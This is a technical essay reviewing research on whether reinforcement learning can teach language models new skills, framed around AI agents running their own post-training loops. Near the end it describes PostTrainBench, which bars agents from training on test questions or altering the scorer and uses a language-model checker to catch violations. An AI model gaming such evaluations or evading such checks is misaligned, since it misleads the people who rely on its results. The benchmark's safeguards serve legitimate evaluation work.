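A base model's pass@256 is not an upper limit on what it can solve. If the model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, sixteen rollouts have a 17% chance of including a correct answer, so ordinary RLVR could start to learn from the problem. Also, 256 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts from one it solves once in 100,000. Both will probably show no successes, but with 4,096 attempts the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the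 second only 4%.

For a loop, the relevant number of attempts is the number it has enough compute to generate and check. A loop that samples 16 rollouts per problem in each of 20 epochs makes 320 attempts at each problem. If its success rate on a problem stayed at one in 100,000, it would have a 0.3% chance of getting even one correct answer. With 100,000 attempts the chance would rise to 63%, but at 10,000 tokens each, those attempts would take a billion tokens per problem. How much a loop can get out of its base model therefore depends partly on its compute.

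The trained model's pass@k mainly measures how well the training method preserved coverage. A fall is a reason to change the method, and it need not be permanent, because the agents still have the base model and earlier checkpoints. They could track which problems each checkpoint solves and return to an earlier one when the number of problems the model can no longer solve grows.

Even a rise in pass@k would not settle whether RL can teach a model new skills, because nobody knows which skills a model trained on trillions of tokens already has. To find out, researchers need tasks for which they control what the base model has learned.

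## Can RL build skills that the base model lacks?

Researchers can control what a model knows by inventing a task that is very unlikely to appear in its pretraining data. They teach the model the basic steps, measure what it can do with them, and then apply RL.

A skill can be new in three senses. Suppose a model has learned to reverse a word and, separately, to delete its vowels. If it already does one after the other in 1% of attempts and RL raises this to 90%, the skill is newly reliable. If it almost never does both and RL teaches it to chain them, the skill is newly composed. A skill is new in the third sense if the model had no useful steps to combine, as with translating the word into a language it had never seen.

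There is strong evidence, including most of the pass@k results above, that RL can make unreliable skills reliable. Experiments on invented tasks show that RL can also build new skills by combining ones the model already has, provided that the training problems require combining them. None of these experiments shows RL building a skill without using any that the model already had.

### Nested string functions

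In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 25 functions that transform a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the names what they did. The researchers first showed the model each function's code and collected the worked answers it got right. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of those answers, so it had to remember what each function did.

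The team then trained the model with RL, rewarding it only for the correct final string. In a two-function problem, the model might have to remove repeated neighbouring letters from "balloon" and reverse the result, which gives "balon" and then "nolab". A three-function problem might also involve deleting the vowels, leaving "nlb". The team built the training problems from one group of functions and the test problems from another, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising combinations.

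| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Imitating correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on those functions to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations of them. RL on pairs of functions also improved accuracy on longer chains, which the model had never trained on. Before the RL on pairs, it had solved 5% or less of the three-function problems and about 1% of the four-function ones.

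The imitation method, rejection fine-tuning, used the same two-function problems. The model attempts each problem, a program keeps the correct answers, and the model is trained to predict their tokens. Rejection fine-tuning failed here, which suggests that the model needed more than training on correct compositions to learn to compose functions.

The model's mistakes changed too. On three-function problems, more than half of its answers had ignored the nesting altogether, for example by applying only one function. After RL on pairs, it never made this mistake. It solved 28% of the problems, and in another 55% it followed the right plan but got one function wrong.

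On problems with five functions, these results also reverse the usual pass@k pattern. The lead from RL on a mix of single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the model could already often solve, the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies found little new ability partly because they used problems that the model could already often solve.

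The ability to compose carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). One version of the model had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning but had done RL only on strings. With three numbers, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 17% without the RL. With four numbers, it was about 6%, while the other models were close to zero. A model that had learned to compose strings but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

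Composing existing skills could give a post-training loop considerable room to improve. With 25 functions, there are 625 ordered pairs and almost 10 million sequences of five. RL on pairs also makes the next level of difficulty trainable. If every four-function problem were equally hard, a group of 16 rollouts would have a 15% chance of containing a correct answer at the original 1% success rate, but a 93% chance at a 15% success rate. Agents could then move on to chains of three and four functions. But accuracy falls steeply with each added function, so this progress wouldn't be automatic.

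One weakness of the experiment is that Llama's pretraining data probably included a lot of code, in which functions are often nested. RL may have revived a general ability to compose functions that Llama had already learned.

### A model whose whole training is known

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on nothing but strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. In one version, the letter a can expand into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. Starting from a, these rules can produce qs, then nds, then ndiq. After pretraining, the model has to work backwards from ndiq to a, and the ordinary solution takes three contractions:

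ndiq → qiq → qs → a

A macro step combines contractions that depend on each other. For example, rewriting nds directly as a combines contracting nd to q and then qs to a. A parallel step makes independent contractions at the same time, as in rewriting ndiq as qs. The pretraining data contained neither kind of shortcut. The team knew all the rules, so a program could classify every step the model wrote as ordinary, macro, parallel or illegal.

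The model had only 256 tokens for an answer, which is enough for the ordinary solution at the easiest of five levels. Each further level needs one more contraction than the last, so the model has to find a shorter route. RL training used only the first three levels.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 held-out problems. Ten of these were at the easiest level, and it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts.

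This result is easy to overstate because the pretrained model's ordinary solutions to the hardest problems were too long for the token limit. With more tokens, it might have solved some of them. RL gave it shorter procedures, built from steps it had already practised. These would still help a self-improvement loop, because they save compute and let a model finish longer tasks.

The shortcuts took a long time to appear. For about the first 5,000 iterations, the model mostly got better at ordinary contractions. Macro steps then spread and overtook ordinary ones at around 12,500 iterations, and parallel steps came even later. By the end, most of the macro steps reused patterns the model had found earlier. In a shorter run, RL would have seemed only to sharpen existing steps.

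Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off. It led the model to try plenty of shortcuts, but many were illegal. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an answer could contain an illegal step and still count as correct. Rejection fine-tuning copies the whole answer, including that step. GRPO also uses the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, it makes a step more common if this difference is positive:

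k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, and an illegal shortcut appears in 1 of those 4 and in 6 of the 12 incorrect ones. GRPO makes the shortcut rarer because it appears in a smaller share of the correct rollouts (25%) than of the incorrect ones (50%). Rejection fine-tuning still trains on the correct rollout that contains it.

Pretraining determined whether shortcuts appeared. The team varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions over expansions. When the data favoured them only weakly, RL never reliably produced macro or parallel steps. A control dataset with as many contractions as a successful version, but fewer in a row, gave similar results to the weak version. The data therefore needed unbroken runs of contractions, not just enough of them.

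This finding matters for a loop that can't repeat pretraining. A base model may know all the parts of a skill and still gain little from RL, because its training data rarely showed those parts in a useful sequence. The experiment does not show whether fine-tuning on such sequences would solve the problem.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task on Qwen3-4B, a general language model, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the gates meaningless names and fine-tuned the model to teach it what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits for which this method fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. Each of these solutions used at least one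 valid macro step, and a program confirmed that every step was correct.

The team also checked which simplifications the model could use on new circuits. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y XOR Y simplifies to false.

| Simplification | Did the RL problems require it? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
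| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model extended what it had learned to a third simplification, which also removes a part whose value never changes. It never used the fourth, which depends on a different idea. These results contradict the claim that RL can't teach a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't, at least when answer length is fixed and the base model gets 1,024 attempts. They also suggest that RL extends skills to closely related cases more easily than to different ones.

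### Choosing between taught strategies

A third experiment found less creativity. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model might start with 5, add 3 and multiply by 4 to get 32, which is 10 modulo 11. In an inversion problem, the model is given the result, 10, and has to find the starting number.

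The team used fine-tuning to teach two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes them, which suits inversion problems. Either strategy can work on both kinds of problem, but the unsuitable one requires awkward algebra. One group of models learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third learned both but chose between them at random.

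The fine-tuning examples had two to five operations. The team then ran RL on problems of either the same length or six to nine operations, and tested all the models on the longer problems:

| Strategies taught | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

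Within about 40 training steps, the models that knew both strategies learned which one to use for which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it accounted for most of the gain. The models also got better at carrying out each strategy, but more slowly. For example, RL on long problems raised the backward-only models' accuracy on inversion problems from 38.9% to 96.0%.

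The same models' accuracy on evaluation problems stayed at about 12%. Forward reasoning would have solved these problems easily, but the models didn't discover it. In this setting, RL could select and improve strategies the models already had, but it didn't produce a new one.

The team also tested composition by chaining small problems together, so that the model needed the answer to one to solve the next. RL used chains of three to five problems. It substantially improved accuracy on the longer chains if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The researchers acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment, where RL taught composition without any worked examples of it.

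### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the models had seen before RL and in how hard the first composed problems were:

| | String functions | Rewriting rules | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters, pretrained on general text | Small, trained from scratch | 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on general text |
| Composed examples before RL | None in fine-tuning, probably many in pretraining | Runs of ordinary steps but no shortcuts | None, or chains of two |
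| Easiest problems in RL that tested composition | Two functions | Problems that ordinary steps could also solve | Chains of three |
| Did RL teach composition? | Yes | Yes | Only with examples of chains of two |

The starting difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. In the string experiment, the model must have solved some two-function problems by itself, because rejection fine-tuning had correct answers to train on. In the arithmetic experiment, RL began with chains of at least three problems. If the model almost never solved such a chain, GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. The arithmetic experiment also had only 1,024 training problems for RL, compared with 50,000 in the string experiment. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is still a guess.

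Across the experiments, practising the parts of a skill wasn't enough for models to learn to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with data structures, such as lists and search trees, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models either on single operations, such as inserting one item, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, but training on sequences improved both. Models still struggled when a task required them to combine results from separate branches. Even models trained on whole tasks of this kind got much worse as the problems grew longer.

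The need for a few composed examples may not be a serious obstacle for a post-training loop. The loop's rules allow supervised fine-tuning, and agents could write short chains themselves if they had a program to check them. They would have to recognise which skills are worth combining and build problems that require the combination. Building a skill would be harder if the base model had no usable parts to combine.

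### Does RL build anything from no existing part?

The experiments on invented tasks include several such failures. The string model couldn't play Countdown without the game's basics, the forward-only and backward-only models didn't find the missing strategy, and Qwen3-4B never used the unrelated logic simplification.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for new strategies more directly. It uses 40 problem generators covering six areas of mathematics to test whether RL-trained Qwen models can go beyond their training problems in three ways. The models improved notably on harder versions of familiar problems, only a little on problems that combined two separately learned skills, and little or not at all on problems that called for a different approach. In one example of the last type, the training problems ask how many words can be spelled with a few given letters, which the model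 can solve by listing the cases. The test problem replaces the numbers with a variable n, so the model can no longer list the cases and has to overcount on purpose, then subtract the words that break the rules.

The result on combined skills may be weak because none of the training problems required combining skills, as Yuan and colleagues argue. This criticism applies less well to the result on new approaches. Even if a training problem required a new approach, the model would be rewarded for using it only after finding it by chance.

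These failures don't prove that RL can never build a skill from nothing. Before language models, RL programs learned to play games from random starting weights. But Yue and colleagues pointed out, in their comparison with Go, that random search is far less likely to succeed with text.

ProRL, a small reasoning model trained with RL for unusually long, is a common example of RL taking a model beyond its starting abilities on ordinary tasks. Its developers reported that it could solve some problems that its starting model failed even with extensive sampling. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, however, the second version of ProRL lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, and the gains amounted to only about 2% of what the starting model could solve. Even a real gain could be a new combination of steps the starting model had already learned, since nobody knows everything it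 had learned.

Some researchers instead look for new skills inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked these features in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over 58 steps of RL. It found 13 features whose scores were near zero early in the run and clearly positive by the end. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and a third to the start of a structured solution. The paper concludes that RL built new reasoning behaviours that the base model didn't have.

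The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The measurements started at step 2 of RL, so they don't include the base model. A feature's score measures how strongly it favours words associated with reasoning over other words, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the feature was inactive. The base model had surely seen phrases such as "we can write", which are common in mathematical text. More new features also didn't mean more skill. Training only on the hardest problems produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems, while training on medium problems produced only 4 unique ones. But the average result on five mathematics tests was 31.9% after training on the hardest problems and 38.1% after training on medium ones, compared with 30.9% for the base model.

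Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used one set of features for the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and all its RL checkpoints, so the features were directly comparable. The features that grew stronger during RL mostly marked formatting, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the base model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so most of the apparent gain came from putting answers in the format the grader expected.

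Longer training did improve the reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But on a related model, Du and colleagues checked 29 school maths problems that the base model had got wrong on its standard attempt and the RL-trained model had got right. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each problem, so on these problems RL had made an existing skill more reliable.

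In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL and with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while RL mostly kept the base model's features and changed them gradually. Strengthening a small set of these features in the base model improved its performance, even on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to find them.

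These studies support the view that RL mostly uses what the base model already has. They can't rule out that RL teaches new compositions of skills, because a model might use familiar features in a new order. For instance, to delete a string's vowels and then reverse it, a model may need only the features it already used for each step.

### Do new mathematical proofs settle the question?

AI systems have recently proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades, so they can produce arguments that weren't in their training data. But this doesn't show what RL contributed, because a proof can be new to mathematics and still combine techniques that the base model learned from textbooks.

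Large-scale search can also find very rare successes without any RL. A system that makes and checks millions of attempts could find a proof that the base model almost never writes.

To measure what RL contributes, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts as the finished system. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory has published such a comparison for its strongest models. Ring-Zero, the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, provides a large-scale comparison, but on competition problems with known answers, where coverage rose early in RL and then levelled off.

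Even if a base model failed a full comparison, its lab would still have to check whether RL had built the proof by combining familiar steps. To do so, it would need to search trillions of tokens of pretraining data for each step, including versions in different notation or from another branch of mathematics.

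## What can the loop do where the base model almost never succeeds?

RLVR provides no training signal on a problem if every rollout fails, so reaching the first success can take a lot of compute. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the loop would need a million rollouts on average to get its first success.

The loop needs far fewer attempts if the problem splits into two steps that a program can check separately. The loop can sample the first step until it passes, keep it, and then sample the second. If the model gets each step right once in a thousand attempts, this takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. In general, n steps with success rate q take about n/q attempts if a program checks each step, but about 1/q^n if it checks only the final answer.

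In practice, models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of a standard set of 17,000 maths problems, even with 32 attempts at each.

### How the cost depends on the base model

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's starting position by the average number of attempts it needs for a best possible answer:

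C = average over problems of 1/p

Here p is the chance that one attempt at the problem succeeds. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, almost all of it from the harder problem. If the loop samples N answers per problem and a program picks the best, the chance of missing a best answer is at most C/N.

Ideally, RL would make the model find these answers on the first attempt, with an amount of training that depends on the base model's C. Huang and colleagues prove that the basic method behind PPO and GRPO can fail to do this. In their example, C starts at no more than 6. Training steadily raises the average reward, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare and progress stalls, even with perfect information about the direction of improvement.

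The example depends on partial credit. It has only one prompt, so with all-or-nothing rewards the average reward would equal the chance of a best answer. With partial credit, the average reward can rise while mediocre answers become more common and the best answer becomes rarer.

Many training methods penalise a model for drifting from its base. In this example, that penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, but penalising drift from a recent, regularly updated checkpoint does. Huang and colleagues prove that, for simplified models that learn only on top of fixed features, several methods of this kind keep the amount of training needed tied to the base model's C. A loop could easily adopt this change, but it would still need a lot of training wherever C is high.

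*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a similar simplified model in which each problem has one correct answer. If the base model produces that answer with probability α, the number of answers that RL has to check grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

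Checking every token removes the exponential growth. Take an answer of 20 tokens with ten options for each. Random guessing needs 10^20 attempts on average to get the whole answer right. If a checker tests the answer so far after each token, guessing takes about ten tries per token, or 200 in total. Few real tasks have such a checker, because it has to recognise a good partial solution to a problem that the model can't solve.

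A better algorithm can't always make up for a base model's poor coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that in the worst case, an algorithm must either test at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows, up to a cap, as the base model's coverage gets worse. Real problems may have structure that makes them easier than the worst case.

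### Is there a strict limit?

Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that RLVR can't reach solutions outside the base model's support, the set of answers it can produce. Their first theorem assumes that the base model gives a correct answer exactly zero probability. The model then never samples that answer, so training never rewards it and its probability stays at zero.

Since language models never assign exactly zero, Wu and colleagues offer a second theorem for answers that are merely too rare to appear in training. It relies on this bound:

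final probability ≤ starting probability × e^(2ηTK)

η is the learning rate, T is the number of tokens in the answer and K is the number of updates. They argue that a negligible starting probability stays negligible after multiplication by any finite number. However, the number can be enormous. With a learning rate of one in a million, 10,000 tokens and 1,000 updates, it is e^20, or about 485 million. The bound would then allow an answer to go from one in a billion to almost one in two.

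The proof also leaves out what the model learns from solving other problems. Reinforcing a technique on an easy problem can make the model more likely to use it on a hard one. And the theorems apply only when the model trains on its own unaided attempts, but a loop can give the model hints, fine-tune it on solutions found elsewhere or let it use tools.

The theory therefore supports the view that the compute needed rises steeply as successes get rarer, but not that the base model sets a fixed limit. How far a loop can go depends on whether its agents can find ways to reach the first success with less compute.

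### Easier problems first

One approach is to train the model on easier problems until it sometimes solves the hard one. If this training raises the success rate on the hard problem from one in a million to one in a thousand, about one in every 125 groups of eight rollouts will contain a success.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a graph puzzle. Several branches lead out from a central point, and the model has to find the path to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the version with ten branches of ten points each. Ordinary RL failed too, as did three methods meant to give more feedback or encourage more varied answers. Two of those methods score each step by how much it raises the chance of success, which gives no signal if no attempt succeeds.

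The researchers then kept ordinary RL and mixed easier puzzles into the training data:

| Puzzles added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard puzzle? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 5 branches of 5 points | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 points | No |
| 5 branches of 2 points | No |
| All three easier kinds | Yes |

When the puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer. When the branches were very short, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helps with ten long branches. A model trained only on the middle version learned to search properly and solved about 65% of the hard puzzles.

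In mathematics, Qu and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or together with 256 easier ones. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the success rate on the hard problems then levelled off lower than when the model trained on them alone. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which RL keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. In a test with two problems, choosing a closely related easy problem reduced the interference but still slowed learning of the hard one.

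The results probably differ because the same method solves every graph puzzle, while competition problems need many different methods. A curriculum works if the model learns something from the easier tasks that it needs for the harder ones.

The gains from RL also depend on how difficult the training problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic maths problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were already familiar or far too hard.

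The right training problems change as the model improves, so Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring them again periodically. An AI agent could do this automatically. *Level Up* (2026) picks problems that mark the step from one level of competence to the next. It found that working through them in order of difficulty beat other curricula in chess and mathematics.

Partial credit can serve the same purpose within a single task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used coding problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct never passed all the tests. It first rewarded the model for the share of tests passed. After this warm-up, the model still wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time, but that was enough to continue training with ordinary all-or-nothing rewards. By the end, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 percentage points. The warm-up works only if passing more tests brings a program closer to a correct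 one. In Huang and colleagues' example, partial credit led away from the best answer.

A loop can also write its own easier problems. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) sorted the most helpful generated problems for 100 difficult maths questions into five kinds, including problems that replaced large numbers with small ones and problems that asked for an intermediate result. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a model writes three easier versions of a problem, then uses their worked solutions to guide its attempt at the original. For an open research question, though, it may be unclear which easier problem leads towards the answer.

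### Hints and partial solutions

A hint shortens the part of the solution the model has to find. Suppose that seeing the first half raises the model's success rate from one in a million to one in ten. A group of eight rollouts then has a 57% chance of including at least one success.

Because the model must eventually solve problems without the hint, Qu and colleagues train it on two versions of each problem, one with the opening of a human-written solution and one without. They train the model to build on the human text but never to copy it. What the model learns with the hint carries over to the original problem, partly because it often reconsiders earlier steps in its reasoning. Compared with standard RL, this method solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. On recent maths competitions, first-attempt accuracy reached up to 58%, compared with 48% for the starting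 model.

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses hints only to generate the rollouts. It then updates the model as if the model had written them in response to the original problem, correcting for the difference in their probability with and without the hints.

Small hints may not be enough on the hardest problems. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) measured how much it helped to replace one step of a model's reasoning with a teacher's step. The benefit was greatest on problems of medium difficulty. When all the model's attempts at a problem had failed, its reasoning often contained several mistakes, so correcting one rarely made the answer correct.

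RL without partial solutions as hints leaves many hard problems unsolved. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of the initially unsolvable problems after 1,200 steps of RL, and progress had stopped by about step 400. The paper proposes showing the model most of a solution at first, then gradually hiding it. But the solutions come from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. A loop at the frontier could use published human solutions instead, but these exist only for problems people have already solved.

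### Search first, then train

If nobody has solved a problem, the loop can search for a solution. For an important problem, it might make a million attempts, keep the one that passes the check, and fine-tune the model on it. Training can then reuse that solution many times without repeating the search.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that learned a correct derivation for one AIME competition problem before RL reached about 85% accuracy on that problem, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. The researchers supplied the derivation, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to find. Solving a problem after seeing its solution is also much less useful than learning a method that works on other problems.

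Tools can make the search easier. One example is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. A model that reasons in text might need twenty correct deductions in a row. At 90% accuracy per deduction, it would get all twenty right only 12% of the time. With the solver, the model only has to translate the problem into constraints correctly, and the program does the deductions.

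*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to work this way. A teacher model attempted problems with the solver, a checker selected the successful attempts, and smaller models learned to imitate them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, followed. Average accuracy on the hard reasoning problems was:

| Parameters | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
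|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| 9 billion | 85.3% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| 27 billion | 96.7% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

The trained models can be more reliable than the teacher, because they learn only from its successes. But imitation can't teach strategies that the teacher never used successfully. For example, the teacher was weak at some kinds of arithmetic, and *Sequent-Prover* suggests using a stronger teacher for those. A loop could replace the teacher with its own model plus a lot of search, though each first success would still take about 1/p attempts. The loop would also need a tool suited to the problem, and no solver can do most of what AI researchers do.

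### Learning from error messages

A failed program often produces an error message that explains what went wrong. Ordinary RLVR reduces this to a reward of zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to turn the model into its own teacher. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers a question. In one of their examples, it writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n.
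2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test. In this case the feedback is "Don't include n."
3. The same model processes its original answer again, this time with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates how probable each token is.
4. SDPO compares the two sets of probabilities. The tokens that add n to the list become less probable, while most others hardly change.
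5. Training moves the model, without the feedback, towards the probabilities that it gave with the feedback.

A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its score is log(0.25), or about −1.4. A token whose probability stays the same scores zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score. SDPO can even learn from a group in which every attempt failed, as long as the feedback is informative.

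On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, versus 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to individual questions that the model solved within 64 attempts less than 3% of the time, or less than about once in 2,100 attempts. SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

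That is a useful reduction in attempts, but if it also held at one success in a million, the loop would still need more than 300,000. SDPO also depends on the model being able to identify its mistake from the feedback. Its advantage was larger for bigger models, which are better at using information in their prompts. If the environment returns only pass or fail, SDPO uses a successful attempt from the same group as feedback, so it still needs a success.

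### More training between pretraining and RL

Mid-training makes the model more likely to succeed before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues started from models pretrained on problems with up to 10 operations and used equal compute for RL, for mid-training, or for a mixture of the two. The mid-training was next-token training on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Using most of the compute for mid-training worked best on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from more RL.

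This fits with *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which also recommends using supervised training to teach all the basic skills and focusing RL on new combinations of them.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data included simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL then included problems from that setting at every level of difficulty. When the simple examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The experiment didn't test whether a loop could add the missing examples after pretraining.

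The full mid-training run used a billion tokens, a tenth as many as pretraining. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the same proportion would be a trillion tokens, far more than the modest fine-tuning that a strict post-training loop allows. A smaller amount might work, but we can't infer that from models with 100 million parameters.

The loop also needs a source of training text. In these experiments, a program generated unlimited problems with correct solutions. A loop can do the same for arithmetic or logic puzzles. For scientific research, it would have to produce large amounts of correct text about things its model can't yet do.

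### What the loop can't supply

RL is a very poor way to learn missing facts. If the only feedback is whether an answer is right, a model may need billions of guesses to find an arbitrary ten-digit number. When one attempt in a million succeeds, each result provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when half of attempts succeed.

If the model lacks a fact that someone has written down, the loop can fine-tune it on the document or let it look the fact up. Broad gaps are harder to fill, because a model trained on little material from a field may lack thousands of connected facts and methods. Supplying them could require something close to new pretraining. If nobody knows the answer, the loop has to run experiments, and some of those need laboratories as well as computers.

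The size of the network is also fixed. In the *Sequent-Prover* results, the 9-billion-parameter model was less accurate after all its training than the 27-billion-parameter model was before any of it. Different training might close that gap. Better tools or longer reasoning can also partly make up for a small network, though longer reasoning uses more compute.

Finally, a loop at the frontier can't rely on distillation, because it has no stronger model to learn from. The best substitute is its own model given an advantage, such as a million attempts, a solver or an error message. This works only if there is a reliable way, outside the model, to tell which attempts are better.

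## How well do AI agents post-train models today?

Agents running a post-training loop could begin by applying published methods, such as the curricula and hints described above. To improve a model beyond what those methods allow, the agents would have to invent better ones. In tests of both abilities, agents do much better at applying known methods than at inventing new ones.

### Ten hours on one chip

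The main test of how well agents apply known methods is PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026. An agent receives a base model, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no training data or starter code, so it must find or write both. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. Another language model checks the agent's code for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

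The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Two are Qwen3 models, and the others are SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The seven tests are:

- GSM8K and AIME 2025, for school and competition mathematics
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- HumanEval, which asks for short programs
- BFCL, which tests function calling, meaning that the model has to write a correct command for another piece of software
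- two open-ended tests, one of creative writing and one of health advice

Each agent therefore does 28 separate jobs and produces 28 specialised models.

The overall score is a weighted average, in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

The official score is that of the developers' own finished models. With these weights, an agent's position between the overall base and official scores equals the average share of the gap that it closes on each test. The March results were:

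| | Overall score | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% | 36% |
| Official models | 51.1% | 100% |

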